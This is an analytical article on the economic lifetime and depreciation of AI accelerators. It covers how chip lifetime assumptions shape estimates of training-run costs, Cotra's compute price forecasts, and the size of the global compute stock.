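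That test gives managers a lot of discretion. The H100 in the example had a book value of $26,700 in December 2025. If its managers expected rents to fall at 0.3 a year, they would forecast $20,900 of future cash and have to write the chip down. At 0.23 a year, the rate at which contract rents had fallen up to October 2025, they would forecast $27,300 and would not have to write it down. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so chips that would fail on their own can pass if they are grouped with a few profitable contracts.

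An Nvidia spokesperson answered the critics by arguing that owners can sell old chips or reuse them for inference and scientific computing. SiliconANGLE describes a six-year "value cascade" of this kind, with the same sequence of jobs that MBI Deep Dives gives for the A100. Princeton CITP accepts the logic but doubts that there are enough buyers for the old chips. It argues that Nvidia's sales to data centres grew enormously, while the smaller companies that might want old chips didn't grow with them. New generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months, so each wave of used chips could reach the market before buyers have absorbed the last. It compares the result to what happened when Tesla cut prices on new cars and used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.

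CITP treats rents as a test of its argument, since renting is the easiest way for most customers to get an old chip. In December 2025 it judged that rents for the H100 and A100 had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin. By Zeoli's estimate that operating cost is $0.40 an hour, this was wrong, because the A100 rented for more than three times that amount and the H100 for about five times. The margin was small only after counting the purchase price, which is a sunk cost. CITP also expected that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, H100s would be uneconomical at any rent in power-limited data centres. Many more Blackwells came into service in 2026, and H100 rents rose by a third.

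But the rise in rents doesn't refute CITP's main worry, which is about a glut. Rents rose during a shortage, when there are buyers for almost any chip. Nobody has yet seen what happens to rents when millions of Blackwell chips come off their first contracts in a market with spare computing capacity.

Other replies to Burry mostly show that old chips remain useful. Alpine Macro's analysts point to Google's old TPUs, and in September 2026 Jensen Huang described Nvidia's chips as durable, productive assets that customers want to rent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November of that year that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that chips lose value because better ones appear, not because they break, and that accounting schedules have little to do with either. Ornn is right about the cause, but obsolescence reduces what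 a chip earns, just as a fault does. All of these replies are compatible with a chip losing 58% of its value in two years, as the illustrative one does, and then working profitably for five more.

Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn about it. Meta suited this because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and doesn't rent computing to outsiders. Rajgopal separates three questions that people in the dispute treat as one: whether the company spreads the chips' cost over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Knowing that an old chip still works doesn't settle any of them. A company could write the chip down over a sensible period and still have made a bad investment, or it could earn well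 from the chip and still have to spend heavily on newer ones to keep up.

Meta uses many of its chips to choose which advertisements to show, and no outside customer pays to use them, so we can't judge from rents whether they earn back their cost. Their value depends on how much extra advertising revenue they produce. Only Meta can estimate that, and even Meta would struggle to separate the chips' contribution from that of its software, data and engineers.

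### What a forecaster can take from an accounting life

An accounting life of five or six years is some evidence that managers expect to use their chips for about that long. It is stronger evidence when the company would rather report a shorter life, or when auditors and lenders with different interests accept the same figure. The accounting life also helps forecasters predict reported profits, which affect how easily a company can raise money for more chips.

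A chip's accounting life is a poor substitute for T in the cost formula. Using Nebius' four years instead of CoreWeave's six would raise the illustrative chip's yearly cost by 36%, purely because of accounting policy. Accounting life also doesn't show when chips leave the compute stock, because at 2026 rents owners had good reason to keep chips running after their book value reached zero.

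## How lifetime enters the estimated cost of a training run

A training run usually occupies a cluster for a few months, after which the chips are used for other work. Anyone estimating the run's cost has to decide how much of the chips' purchase price to charge to those months. This amount, called the amortised cost, depends on how long the chips will last or how quickly they lose value.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 of the illustrative chips, which cost $1.28 billion installed. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 90 days and uses 69 million chip-hours, or about 7,930 chip-years. Researchers have used three methods to estimate the cost of runs like this one. Applied to this run, the methods give totals ranging from about $94 million to $178 million.

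### A fixed replacement time

The simplest method is straight-line depreciation over a fixed number of years. Ben Cottier used it in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 AI systems:

hardware cost = (training time / replacement time) × number of chips × price per chip

Training time is the number of hours each chip spends on the run. Replacement time is the number of hours the owner uses a chip before replacing it. Cottier seldom knew how many chips a developer had used, so he started from the FLOP in the run instead. He multiplied a chip's FLOP/s per dollar by 35% utilisation and by the replacement time to get FLOP per dollar, then divided the run's FLOP by that figure to estimate its cost.

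Cottier set the replacement time at two years for every system because Cotra had done so. He gave his own reasons only for his 90% confidence range of one to four years. Replacing chips after less than a year of continuous use seemed unreasonable to him, since Nvidia releases new data-centre GPUs only about every two years and swapping hardware is expensive. Keeping them for more than four years also seemed unreasonable, judging by when AI developers had moved to better chips.

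Those reasons concern how long developers use a chip to train large models, not its economic lifetime. The top of Cottier's range is close to the 3.9-year median frontier lifespan that Epoch AI later measured for recent chips.

The 90-day run takes up about an eighth of a two-year replacement time, so its hardware cost under the formula is $159 million. With a replacement time of one year the cost is $317 million, and with four years it is $79 million.

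Using the illustrative chip's economic lifetime of 7.3 years as the replacement time gives $43 million, which is too low because straight-line depreciation charges too little in a chip's early years, when developers tend to do their largest runs. In the lifetime model with g at 0.3, a one-year-old chip loses about $2,720 in value over 90 days, or $87 million for the whole cluster. Cottier's formula gives the same figure if the replacement time is 3.6 years, half the economic lifetime. Two years is too short, but for a run on young chips it is no further off than 7.3 years.

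### Exponential depreciation

A year later, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and several colleagues replaced the fixed lifetime with a rate of depreciation, ρ. They set it at their rate of hardware progress, 0.32 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude). If a chip is a years old when the run starts and the run lasts d years, then

start value per chip = P · e^(−ρa)

amortised cost = start value × number of chips × (1 − e^(−ρd))

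The last bracket is the share of the start value that the chips lose during the run. Developers often don't disclose how many chips they used or for how long, but researchers can estimate chip-hours from the FLOP in the run. The paper therefore uses an approximation that needs only the total amount of chip time:

amortised cost ≈ start value × chip-years × ρ

If the example chips are one year old when the run starts, each is worth about $29,000. Multiplying by 7,930 chip-years and by 0.32 gives $74 million. The exact formula gives $71 million, so the approximation is good enough for a run of this length. For a run lasting a full year, the approximation would give a cost of 32% of the chips' starting value, while the exact formula would give 28%.

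This method sets no retirement date for a chip, but its annual charges can be converted into equivalent replacement times. A new chip loses value at a rate of $12,900 a year, which is the same charge as spreading its price evenly over 3.1 years. The charge for a one-year-old chip corresponds to 4.3 years, and the charge for a two-year-old chip to 5.9 years. A run on older chips therefore costs less per chip-hour, a difference that could not be calculated with Cottier's first formula.

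The installed price can affect the estimate as much as depreciation does. The 2024 paper multiplies the price of a single GPU by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. With those factors, a $30,000 H100 would cost about $60,500 installed, rather than the illustrative $40,000, and the amortised cost of the run would rise by half. The 1.64 factor is an average for three older Nvidia chips, and an outside breakdown of an H100 server's cost implies about 1.4.

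### Rental prices

The third method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. The analyst doesn't need to assume a lifetime, because the rent already reflects what owners need to earn and what customers will pay. At $2 an hour, the contract rent for an H100 in late 2024, the run costs $139 million. That rent comes to $17,500 per chip per year. Subtracting the cost of operating the chip leaves $15,000, the same annual charge that a replacement time of 2.7 years would give.

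Here are the results for the same run. The totals for the first two methods include $20 million of running costs, which the rent already covers:

| Method | Hardware alone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time of two years | $159 million | $178 million |
| Replacement time of four years | $79 million | $99 million |
| Exponential, new chips | $102 million | $122 million |
| Exponential, one-year-old chips | $74 million | $94 million |
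| Rent of $1.70 an hour (October 2025) | – | $118 million |
| Rent of $2.00 an hour (late 2024) | – | $139 million |
| Rent of $2.40 an hour (April 2026) | – | $167 million |

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the rental estimate rose 41%. Over the same six months, the exponential method would have lowered the hardware cost by about 15%, because the chips were half a year older.

Analysts using this method have to choose among several rents. In August 2022, Google charged 55% less for its TPU v4 on a three-year commitment than on demand, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 paper uses the three-year price by default. Its researchers asked cloud companies for quotes, which were well below the published prices, and judged that the three-year price was closest to what a developer would be offered even for a shorter contract. But a three-year price also covers later years, when both sides may expect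 rents to be lower. If rents fall at a rate of 0.3 a year, their average over three years is 34% below the starting rent, so a developer who rents for only the first three months should expect to pay more than the three-year price.

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on amortised hardware plus energy. They explain that many developers own their hardware, so rental prices overstate what those developers pay. The 2023 report had also treated rental prices as an upper bound because they include the cloud company's profit.

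Profit probably accounts for only part of the gap. Electricity for the illustrative run, including power for the rest of the server and for cooling, costs about $9 million, so hardware plus energy comes to $83 million on the exponential method. Renting at $2 costs $139 million, but the lifetime model, in which owners earn only the return investors require, puts the full cost at about $127 million. Most of the gap therefore comes from costs that the hardware-plus-energy method omits or understates.

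There are few real bills to compare with these estimates. The 2024 paper checks two models whose developers published both their costs and their use of hardware:

| Model | Cost from developers' figures | Amortised estimate | Rental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

The BLOOM cost is partly an estimate, based on the assumption that the final run accounted for the same share of the project's €3 million grant as of its energy use, about 37%. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, while the rental estimate was too high for one and too low for the other. Two models are too few to show which method is better, but these results don't suggest that the amortised method overstates costs.

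### GPT-4 and later models

The 2024 paper is best known for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, in amortised hardware and energy, on hardware that cost $800 million to acquire. The twentyfold difference follows from the paper's rules. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and the paper allows 90 days for delivery, so it counts the chip as available from August 2020. If the run took three months, the chips were about 1.75 years old at the start and worth 57% of their original price. The run then used up nearly 8% of that remaining value, which is 4.4% of $800 million, or $35 million. Energy brings the total close to $40 million.

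This calculation depreciates a chip from the date its design became available, even if the developer bought it much later. That makes little difference if the price of new chips falls as fast as the formula assumes, but prices have often fallen more slowly. The 2023 report found that the A100's price fell only about 15% in its first two years, and that the prices of six Nvidia data-centre GPUs fell 7% on average. The trend in price-performance implied a fall of 43%. If OpenAI had bought new A100s in early 2022 for 85% of the launch price, the cluster would have cost $680 million, and three months' depreciation would have been $53 million instead of $35 million.

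The paper's 90% range for amortised costs on GPUs is 0.3 to 4 times its central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Most of that uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The purchase cost is more certain, with a range of 0.5 to 2 times the estimate.

The three methods give different costs for GPT-3 as well. Cottier assumed a two-year replacement time, which put an Nvidia V100 at $0.52 an hour and the training run at $1.1 million. Epoch AI now lists GPT-3 at $2 million using the exponential method, which also counts servers, networking and energy. The cloud company Lambda estimated $4.6 million at a rental price of $1.50 an hour. Lambda also assumed 25% utilisation, compared with Cottier's 35%, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 between their estimates. The difference in hourly price accounts for the remaining factor of nearly three.

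The growth of training costs is better established than their level. Among frontier models, amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and rental cost grew 2.5-fold. If an analyst assumes too short a lifetime for every model, every estimate is too high by the same factor and the growth rate doesn't change. The growth rate would be wrong only if lifetimes had changed. If the estimates assumed a fixed replacement time, but chips at the end of eight years lasted three times as long as those at the start, the corrected growth rate would be 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

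The paper projected from GPT-4 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Costs have since grown faster than that projection assumed. xAI's Grok 4, published in July 2025, cost about $490 million according to Epoch AI, which implies growth of roughly threefold a year since GPT-4. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* had training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits with two other trends on the same page. The computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, so dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of 3.4-fold a year.

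Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost in two ways, both starting from 246 million H100-hours. The first multiplied those hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The second used the rate of hardware improvement to estimate how long the chips would take to depreciate, charged the run for its share of that time, and added electricity. Both gave $490 million. At the middle of Epoch AI's price range, electricity accounts for about $40 million of the second estimate, which leaves $1.83 per chip-hour for hardware. If an H100 costs $40,000 installed, that corresponds to a replacement time of 2.5 years.

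The two methods probably agreed because H100 rents had fallen so far by mid-2025. At the higher rents of 2026, they would have diverged again.

Several recent estimates use only rental prices. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The rental method suits GPT-4.5 because OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies. But the rental price is almost as uncertain as the cluster size and run length. Epoch AI's database of AI models still uses amortised hardware plus energy, and it gives a cost for only 225 of its 3,731 models.

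### Why the depreciation rate seems to matter so little

The 0.14 rate is an estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.18. The 2024 paper recalculated its costs at both ends of that interval and at an extreme rate of 0.3, based on an Nvidia claim that the inference performance of a single GPU had improved a thousandfold in a decade. On average, costs fell by 15% at 0.10, rose by 10% at 0.18, and rose by 30% at 0.3, which is more than double the original rate.

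The reason is that the rate enters the formula twice. From the approximation above,

cost per chip-hour ∝ ρ · e^(−ρa)

With a higher ρ, the chips lose a larger share of their value during the run, but they are also worth less when it starts. These two effects partly cancel, to a degree that depends on the chips' age, a. Differentiating the cost with respect to ρ shows that it rises until ρ reaches 1/a, then falls.

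These are the changes in hardware cost relative to the 0.14 rate:

| Age of chips at start of run | Rate of 0.10 | Rate of 0.18 | Rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −29% | +29% | +114% |
| 1 year | −22% | +17% | +48% |
| 2 years | −14% | +7% | +3% |
| 3 years | −6% | −2% | −29% |

The paper's averages lie between the rows for one and two years, which suggests that a typical run started on chips about one to two years old. For three-year-old chips, 1/a is close to the original ρ of 0.32, so a large increase or decrease in the rate lowers the cost.

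The small average changes are therefore a poor guide to a run on new hardware, where there is no earlier depreciation to offset a faster rate and the cost is proportional to the rate. Even with one-year-old chips, replacing 0.14 with Epoch AI's newest growth rate for price-performance, 0.17, would raise the hardware cost of the illustrative run from $74 million to about $85 million.

The age of the chips is uncertain too. Assuming earlier chip delivery and a later start to training lowered the 2024 paper's cost estimates by 4%, while assuming later delivery and an earlier start raised them by 10%.

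All of these tests keep the same exponential curve. Switching to Cottier's earlier method with a two-year replacement time raises the hardware cost of the run from $74 million to $159 million. That is a far bigger change than any rate in the paper's test produces for one-year-old chips.

### What the estimates leave out

Chips lose value while they are idle, and neither purchase-based method includes that loss unless the analyst adjusts for it. If the cluster is in use 80% of the time, spreading the cost of idle time over the hours of use raises the exponential estimate from $74 million to $93 million. In Cottier's formula, a chip replaced after two calendar years has provided only 1.6 years of use, so the hardware cost rises from $159 million to $198 million.

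Some idle time is hard to avoid. When a run ends, the developer may not yet have another run ready or enough users to fill the chips with inference. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips also sit idle during research, while staff wait between experiments, deal with failed jobs and fix bugs.

Failures are a smaller omission. The 2024 paper leaves them out because Nvidia's warranty covers defects, and because chips would last reasonably long even on a pessimistic reading of the evidence. BLOOM's developers had one or two failures a week on a cluster of 384 A100s. If two failures a week each destroyed a chip, the average chip would last 3.7 years. At a more realistic failure rate of 1% a year, the illustrative run would lose about 80 chips, worth $2.3 million. At 9% a year, the rate if every GPU fault in Meta's Llama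 3 run had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about $21 million, which is too much to leave out of the estimate.

The purchase-based methods also omit interest, which at 10% would add about $22 million to the run. The 2024 paper doesn't count buildings, maintenance or data-centre staff either. The illustrative running cost of $2,500 a year allows for floor space and repairs, so the totals in the table of methods already include some of these costs.

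Epoch AI counts many more of these costs in its model of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, including the building, land, staff, maintenance, taxes and interest. It estimates the total at about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The chips' lifetime therefore matters nearly as much when the other costs are included.

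The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. The 2024 paper estimates that developers use 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as in the final run, with a median of 2.2, because of experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments. Counting all of this computation raises GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million. Research staff account for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models the paper examines in detail.

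Denain and Wu find that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The OpenAI figure itself depends on an assumed lifetime. Investor documents showed $1 billion of research computing for 2024, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI was using four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7% of it.

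### Which cost to use

The right method depends on what the estimate is for. If the question is who could afford to train a model like GPT-4, the $800 million purchase price is more relevant than the $40 million amortised cost, because a developer has to obtain the whole cluster before it can start. Renting doesn't always require a smaller commitment. If cloud companies insist on three-year contracts, renting 32,000 chips at $2 an hour each would commit a developer to spending $1.7 billion, which is more than the chips cost to buy.

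For a developer that rents chips only for as long as it needs them, the cost of a run is the rent it pays. For a developer that owns its cluster, the cost depends on what else it could do with the chips. If it could rent them out, training a model means giving up that income. In April 2026, the illustrative run would have cost such an owner up to $167 million in lost rent, regardless of what it had paid for the chips or how far it had written them down. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the run would have cost at most $20 million in running costs.

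Amortised cost is more useful than rental prices for comparing models trained years apart, because a temporary chip shortage doesn't distort it. It also suits long-range forecasts, because nobody knows what chips will rent for in 2035. A forecaster estimating the cost of a large training run should use exponential depreciation, or a replacement time of three to four years, and add running costs and interest. Spreading the price over the chip's full economic lifetime makes more sense for computation that continues throughout that lifetime, such as answering users' queries.

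## How slower progress would make computation cheaper

Cottier and colleagues depreciate chips as fast as new hardware improves. If hardware improved more slowly, chips would hold their value longer, and a training run on the same chips would cost less. Ajeya Cotra included this effect in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She reasoned that when progress slows, buyers will keep chips longer and spread the price over more years, which would roughly halve the cost of each operation.

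Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* lists this as one of five factors in Cotra's report that could together raise FLOP per dollar about 144-fold in twenty years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer life | 2 |
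| Economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation | 2 |

Cotra's report, as quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, divides the factor of 6 into two parts. Cotra thought that moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost, and that better designs could cut the total cost by a factor of 3. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give the remaining factor of 2.

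A 144-fold gain in twenty years means doubling every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed. Without the gain from longer GPU lifetimes, the doubling time would be 3.2 years.

### Chipmakers' savings and buyers' savings

Two of the factors are easy to confuse because slower progress causes both. Heim distinguished them in reply to a reader's question. A chipmaker that sells one design for longer can spread its research costs over more years of sales, and competition should then push the price down. Buyers save separately because the chip takes longer to become obsolete, so they can spread whatever they paid over a longer period.

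The chipmaker's saving lowers the purchase price P, so it appears in price-performance data. The buyer's saving does not change P, but it lowers the amount the buyer has to recover each year.

A factor of two seems high for the chipmaker's saving. If product cycles became four times as long, a chip's price would halve only if research made up two-thirds of it to begin with. The buyer's saving is easier to check because it depends only on interest and the rate of progress.

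### The yearly cost of holding a chip

Suppose for now that a chip costs nothing to run and never fails. Owning it still costs money in two ways. The owner has P dollars tied up that could have earned interest elsewhere, which costs i × P a year. The chip also loses value as newer ones improve. After a year, P dollars buy e^g times as much speed, so a sensible buyer would pay only P · e^(−g) for the old chip. For a new chip, the value falls at a yearly rate of g × P. Adding the two costs gives

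yearly cost = P × (i + g)

Economists call this the user cost of capital. The lifetime equation gives the same answer when running costs are zero. Earnings that start at R0 and fall at rate g forever are worth R0/(i + g) today, and competition makes that equal to P.

These are the results for the illustrative $40,000 chip at 8% interest:

| | Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | Every 10 years |
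|---|---|---|
| g | 0.277 | 0.069 |
| Interest | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Loss of value | $11,100 | $2,800 |
| Yearly cost | $14,300 | $6,000 |
| Years of straight-line depreciation that give the same charge | 2.8 | 6.7 |

The yearly cost falls by a factor of 2.4, although the chip has the same price and speed in both columns. Cotra's factor of two is therefore reasonable. At 8% interest, the yearly cost halves if the doubling time lengthens from 2.5 years to about seven.

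### A gain that comes only once

Slower progress lowers the cost of using today's chips, but it also means that tomorrow's chips will be worse than they would have been. The next table follows the cost of 10^18 useful FLOP on a newly bought chip, counting only interest and loss of value:

| Years after the slowdown | If doubling had continued every 2.5 years | If doubling slows to every 10 years |
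|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.13 | $0.47 |
| 2.5 | $0.57 | $0.40 |
| 5 | $0.28 | $0.34 |
| 10 | $0.07 | $0.24 |

At the old rate of progress, a 2.4-fold fall in cost would have taken 3.1 years. The slowdown keeps computation cheaper for 4.2 years, rather than 3.1, because hardware still improves slowly. After ten years, computation costs more than three times as much as it would have without the slowdown.

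Even if progress stopped completely, the owner would still pay interest, so buyers could gain at most a factor of about 4.5, equivalent to 5.4 years of progress at the old rate.

Buyers also don't get the full gain while chip prices are still falling, because a cheaper new chip reduces the value of an old one just as a faster new chip does. In Cotra's list, chipmakers' research savings and economies of scale together reduce costs fourfold. If chip prices fell by that factor over ten years, g would be about 0.14 during those years even if chips got no faster. Buyers would gain 1.6-fold while prices were falling and get the rest only after prices levelled off.

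### Missing the gain or counting it twice

A forecast's starting prices determine whether it should include a separate allowance for longer lifetimes. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years until 2030 and every ten years after that. Between 2025 and 2035, price-performance rises 5.7-fold and the yearly cost of holding a $40,000 chip falls 2.4-fold. If rents adjust fully, the two changes together cut the cost of an operation 13.5-fold.

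A forecaster who tracks purchase prices and assumes a fixed lifetime will see only the 5.7-fold improvement. Cottier's 2023 method has this problem because it assumes a two-year replacement time. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) compares purchase prices with peak speeds and leaves out both lifetime and operating costs, so a change in how long buyers keep their chips would not affect its trend.

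Rental prices already include the gain from longer chip lifetimes, because competition makes owners charge less when their chips lose value more slowly. A forecaster who measures the 13.5-fold fall in rents and then multiplies by 2.4 for longer lifetimes counts the gain twice and gets a 32-fold fall.

Extrapolating the rental trend is also a mistake, even without the extra factor. A 13.5-fold fall in ten years looks like a halving every 2.7 years, which almost completely hides the slowdown. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2045 would predict another 13.5-fold fall, but the true fall would be only twofold. Projecting P and g separately and calculating the yearly cost from them avoids both errors.

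According to Hadshar, Cotra started from the rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour. That price reflected how quickly owners at the time expected chips to lose value, so it could fall if progress later slowed. Her five factors explain how prices could keep halving about every 2.5 years, as she assumed, so applying them on top of that rate would count the same progress twice.

Hadshar's comparison probably misses part of the gain. It uses forecasts of the price of a chip's speed made by superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, and Hadshar puts that rate into Cotra's model in place of her 2.5 years. But the forecasts were of a chip's retail price at release, and Cotra's model requires the cost of an operation. With the superforecasters'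 estimates for prices, spending and algorithms, the model's median date for transformative AI is about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. If progress slowed from 2.5 years to 4.1, the yearly cost of holding a chip would fall by a factor of 1.4 at 8% interest. That equals only about two years of progress at the slower rate, so it would not close much of the gap between the two forecasts.

### What could make the gain smaller

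The gain depends heavily on the interest rate. If the doubling time again lengthens from 2.5 years to ten, the yearly cost falls by these factors:

| Interest rate | Fall in yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0× |
| 4% | 2.9× |
| 8% | 2.4× |
| 15% | 1.9× |
| 20% | 1.8× |

An owner who borrows at a high rate gains less from slower progress because it does not reduce interest payments. When progress is slow, interest at 8% is already more than half of the yearly cost.

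Running costs also reduce the gain. With running costs of $2,500 a year, the full lifetime equation implies that a new chip must earn $20,800 a year when price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and $10,200 a year when it doubles every ten. The gain is then 2.0-fold, the same as Cotra's figure.

Running costs would matter even more if all of Cotra's factors materialised. If her last three factors cut the illustrative chip's holding cost eightfold, from $14,300 to $1,800 a year, its running costs of $2,500 would exceed its holding cost, and the total would fall by a factor of only 3.9. Heim, citing Cotra, notes that energy could become the largest cost of computation once innovation stalls and hardware gets cheaper. Electricity is only $600 of the illustrative chip's running costs, so cooling, space and repairs would also have to get cheaper for that to happen.

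Physical wear would reduce the gain from slower progress less than it might seem. In the lifetime model, the slowdown lengthens a chip's economic life from 7.6 years to about 20, and nobody knows whether today's GPUs can last that long. But most of the gain comes from the chip holding its value better in its early years. The gain would still be 1.9-fold if every chip failed at ten years, and 1.6-fold if every chip failed at six.

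If chips also fail at random at a rate δ, the formula becomes P × (i + g + δ). With running costs again left out, a failure rate of 4%, like that of Titan's replacement GPUs, reduces the gain from 2.4-fold to 2.1-fold. At *GATE*'s rate of 30%, the gain would be only 1.5-fold, because most chips would fail before their owners could benefit from slower obsolescence.

Chipmakers might also keep some of the gain. If rents stayed the same, a chip that lost value more slowly would be worth up to 2.4 times as much to a buyer, and a chipmaker with little competition could charge more for it. But slower progress would also give rivals time to catch up, which would push prices down. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger. During a shortage, rents might not fall at all.

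### How Cotra's price assumptions have fared

So far the slowdown hasn't happened. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra expected progress to level off only after a millionfold improvement. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than the 2.5 years she assumed.

Faster progress makes a chip more expensive to own. With a g of 0.40 and 8% interest, the illustrative chip costs $19,200 a year, about a third more than at Cotra's rate. The faster progress takes about two and a half years to make up for this higher cost.

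Cotra's growth rate for FLOP per dollar was fairly close, but her estimates of the level were less accurate. Hadshar quotes the three corrections Cotra made to her starting price in 2022. The A100 had turned out to be two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100, big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. These corrections raised Cotra's forecast for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18.

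The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17. Hadshar compared both forecasts with a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI and concluded that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate, but rents suggest that the superforecasters were closer. At the October 2025 contract rent of $1.70 an hour, the illustrative chip performs about 8.5 × 10^17 useful FLOP per dollar. That is close to the superforecasters' figure, twice Cotra's original forecast, and less than a quarter of her revised one. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the chip's figure, but it would still be less than half of Cotra's revised forecast.

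Cotra warned that her hardware prices were the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" in her report, and thought them plausible only until about 2040. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, criticised her model for using a fixed halving time for prices instead of a range that changes over time. This criticism is stronger under the yearly-cost formula, because changing the halving time also changes the price level immediately.

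Even a twofold error in the price of computation changes Cotra's dates only slightly. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the effective computation available for training, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more FLOP, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At the actual rate, halving the price of computation would bring a given level of AI forward by about three and a half months, compared with about six and a half at the expected rate.

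## How retirement changes the compute available for training

A chip's lifetime affects how much compute is available as well as what it costs. If owners keep chips for six years instead of three, the same purchases leave more chips running at any moment. The difference is small when purchases are growing quickly, because nearly all the chips in service are new, but it becomes large once growth slows.

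### A model of the stock

The compute stock is the total FLOP/s of all accelerators in service, which equals everything owners have added minus everything they have retired. Suppose owners now add A FLOP/s a year, additions have been growing at a continuous rate n, and every chip serves exactly T years. Additions made a years ago were then A · e^(−na), and all of them younger than T are still running:

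stock = ∫ from 0 to T of A · e^(−na) da = A × (1 − e^(−nT)) / n

With no growth, this becomes A × T.

Some models instead assume that a constant fraction δ of the surviving chips leaves service each year, whatever their age. Then

stock = A / (n + δ)

Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If additions grow as fast as the stock, n is the natural logarithm of 2.6, or 0.956. This assumption is roughly right, because Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

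The next table gives the size of the stock, in years' worth of additions at the current rate:

| Growth per year | Chips serve 3 years | Chips serve 6 years | Gain from the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 0.99 | 1.04 | 6% |
| 2-fold | 1.26 | 1.42 | 13% |
| 1.3-fold | 2.08 | 3.02 | 46% |
| None | 3.00 | 6.00 | 100% |

Doubling the lifetime of GPUs from three years to six keeps three more years of purchases in service. If additions grow 2.6-fold a year, those older purchases total only about 6% (1/2.6³) of the most recent three years' purchases, so they increase the stock by about 6%. In general, if additions grow at a continuous annual rate n, doubling a lifetime of T years multiplies the stock by 1 + e^(−nT).

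Additions of compute would grow roughly 1.3-fold a year if spending on chips levelled off while the chips kept improving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, close to the long-run g of 0.28. For additions to stop growing, hardware progress would have to stop too, or spending would have to fall as fast as chips improved.

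Even 6% of the stock is a lot of computing. Researchers often count chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100, so the illustrative chip counts as about one. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the model, chips between three and six years old would make up about 1.1 million of these, roughly as much computing as Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the time. The true number was probably a little lower because of the surge in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia data-centre chips in service at the end of 2022 came to about 0.86 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the 20 million.

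In a boom, installation delays affect the number of working chips more than chip lifetimes do. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, but only about 12 million if they take six. An extra three months of delay therefore reduces the working stock by a fifth to a quarter, while cutting the lifetime from six years to three reduces it by about a twentieth.

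### When spending levels off

AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate for long. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies had been raising theirs by about 70% a year.

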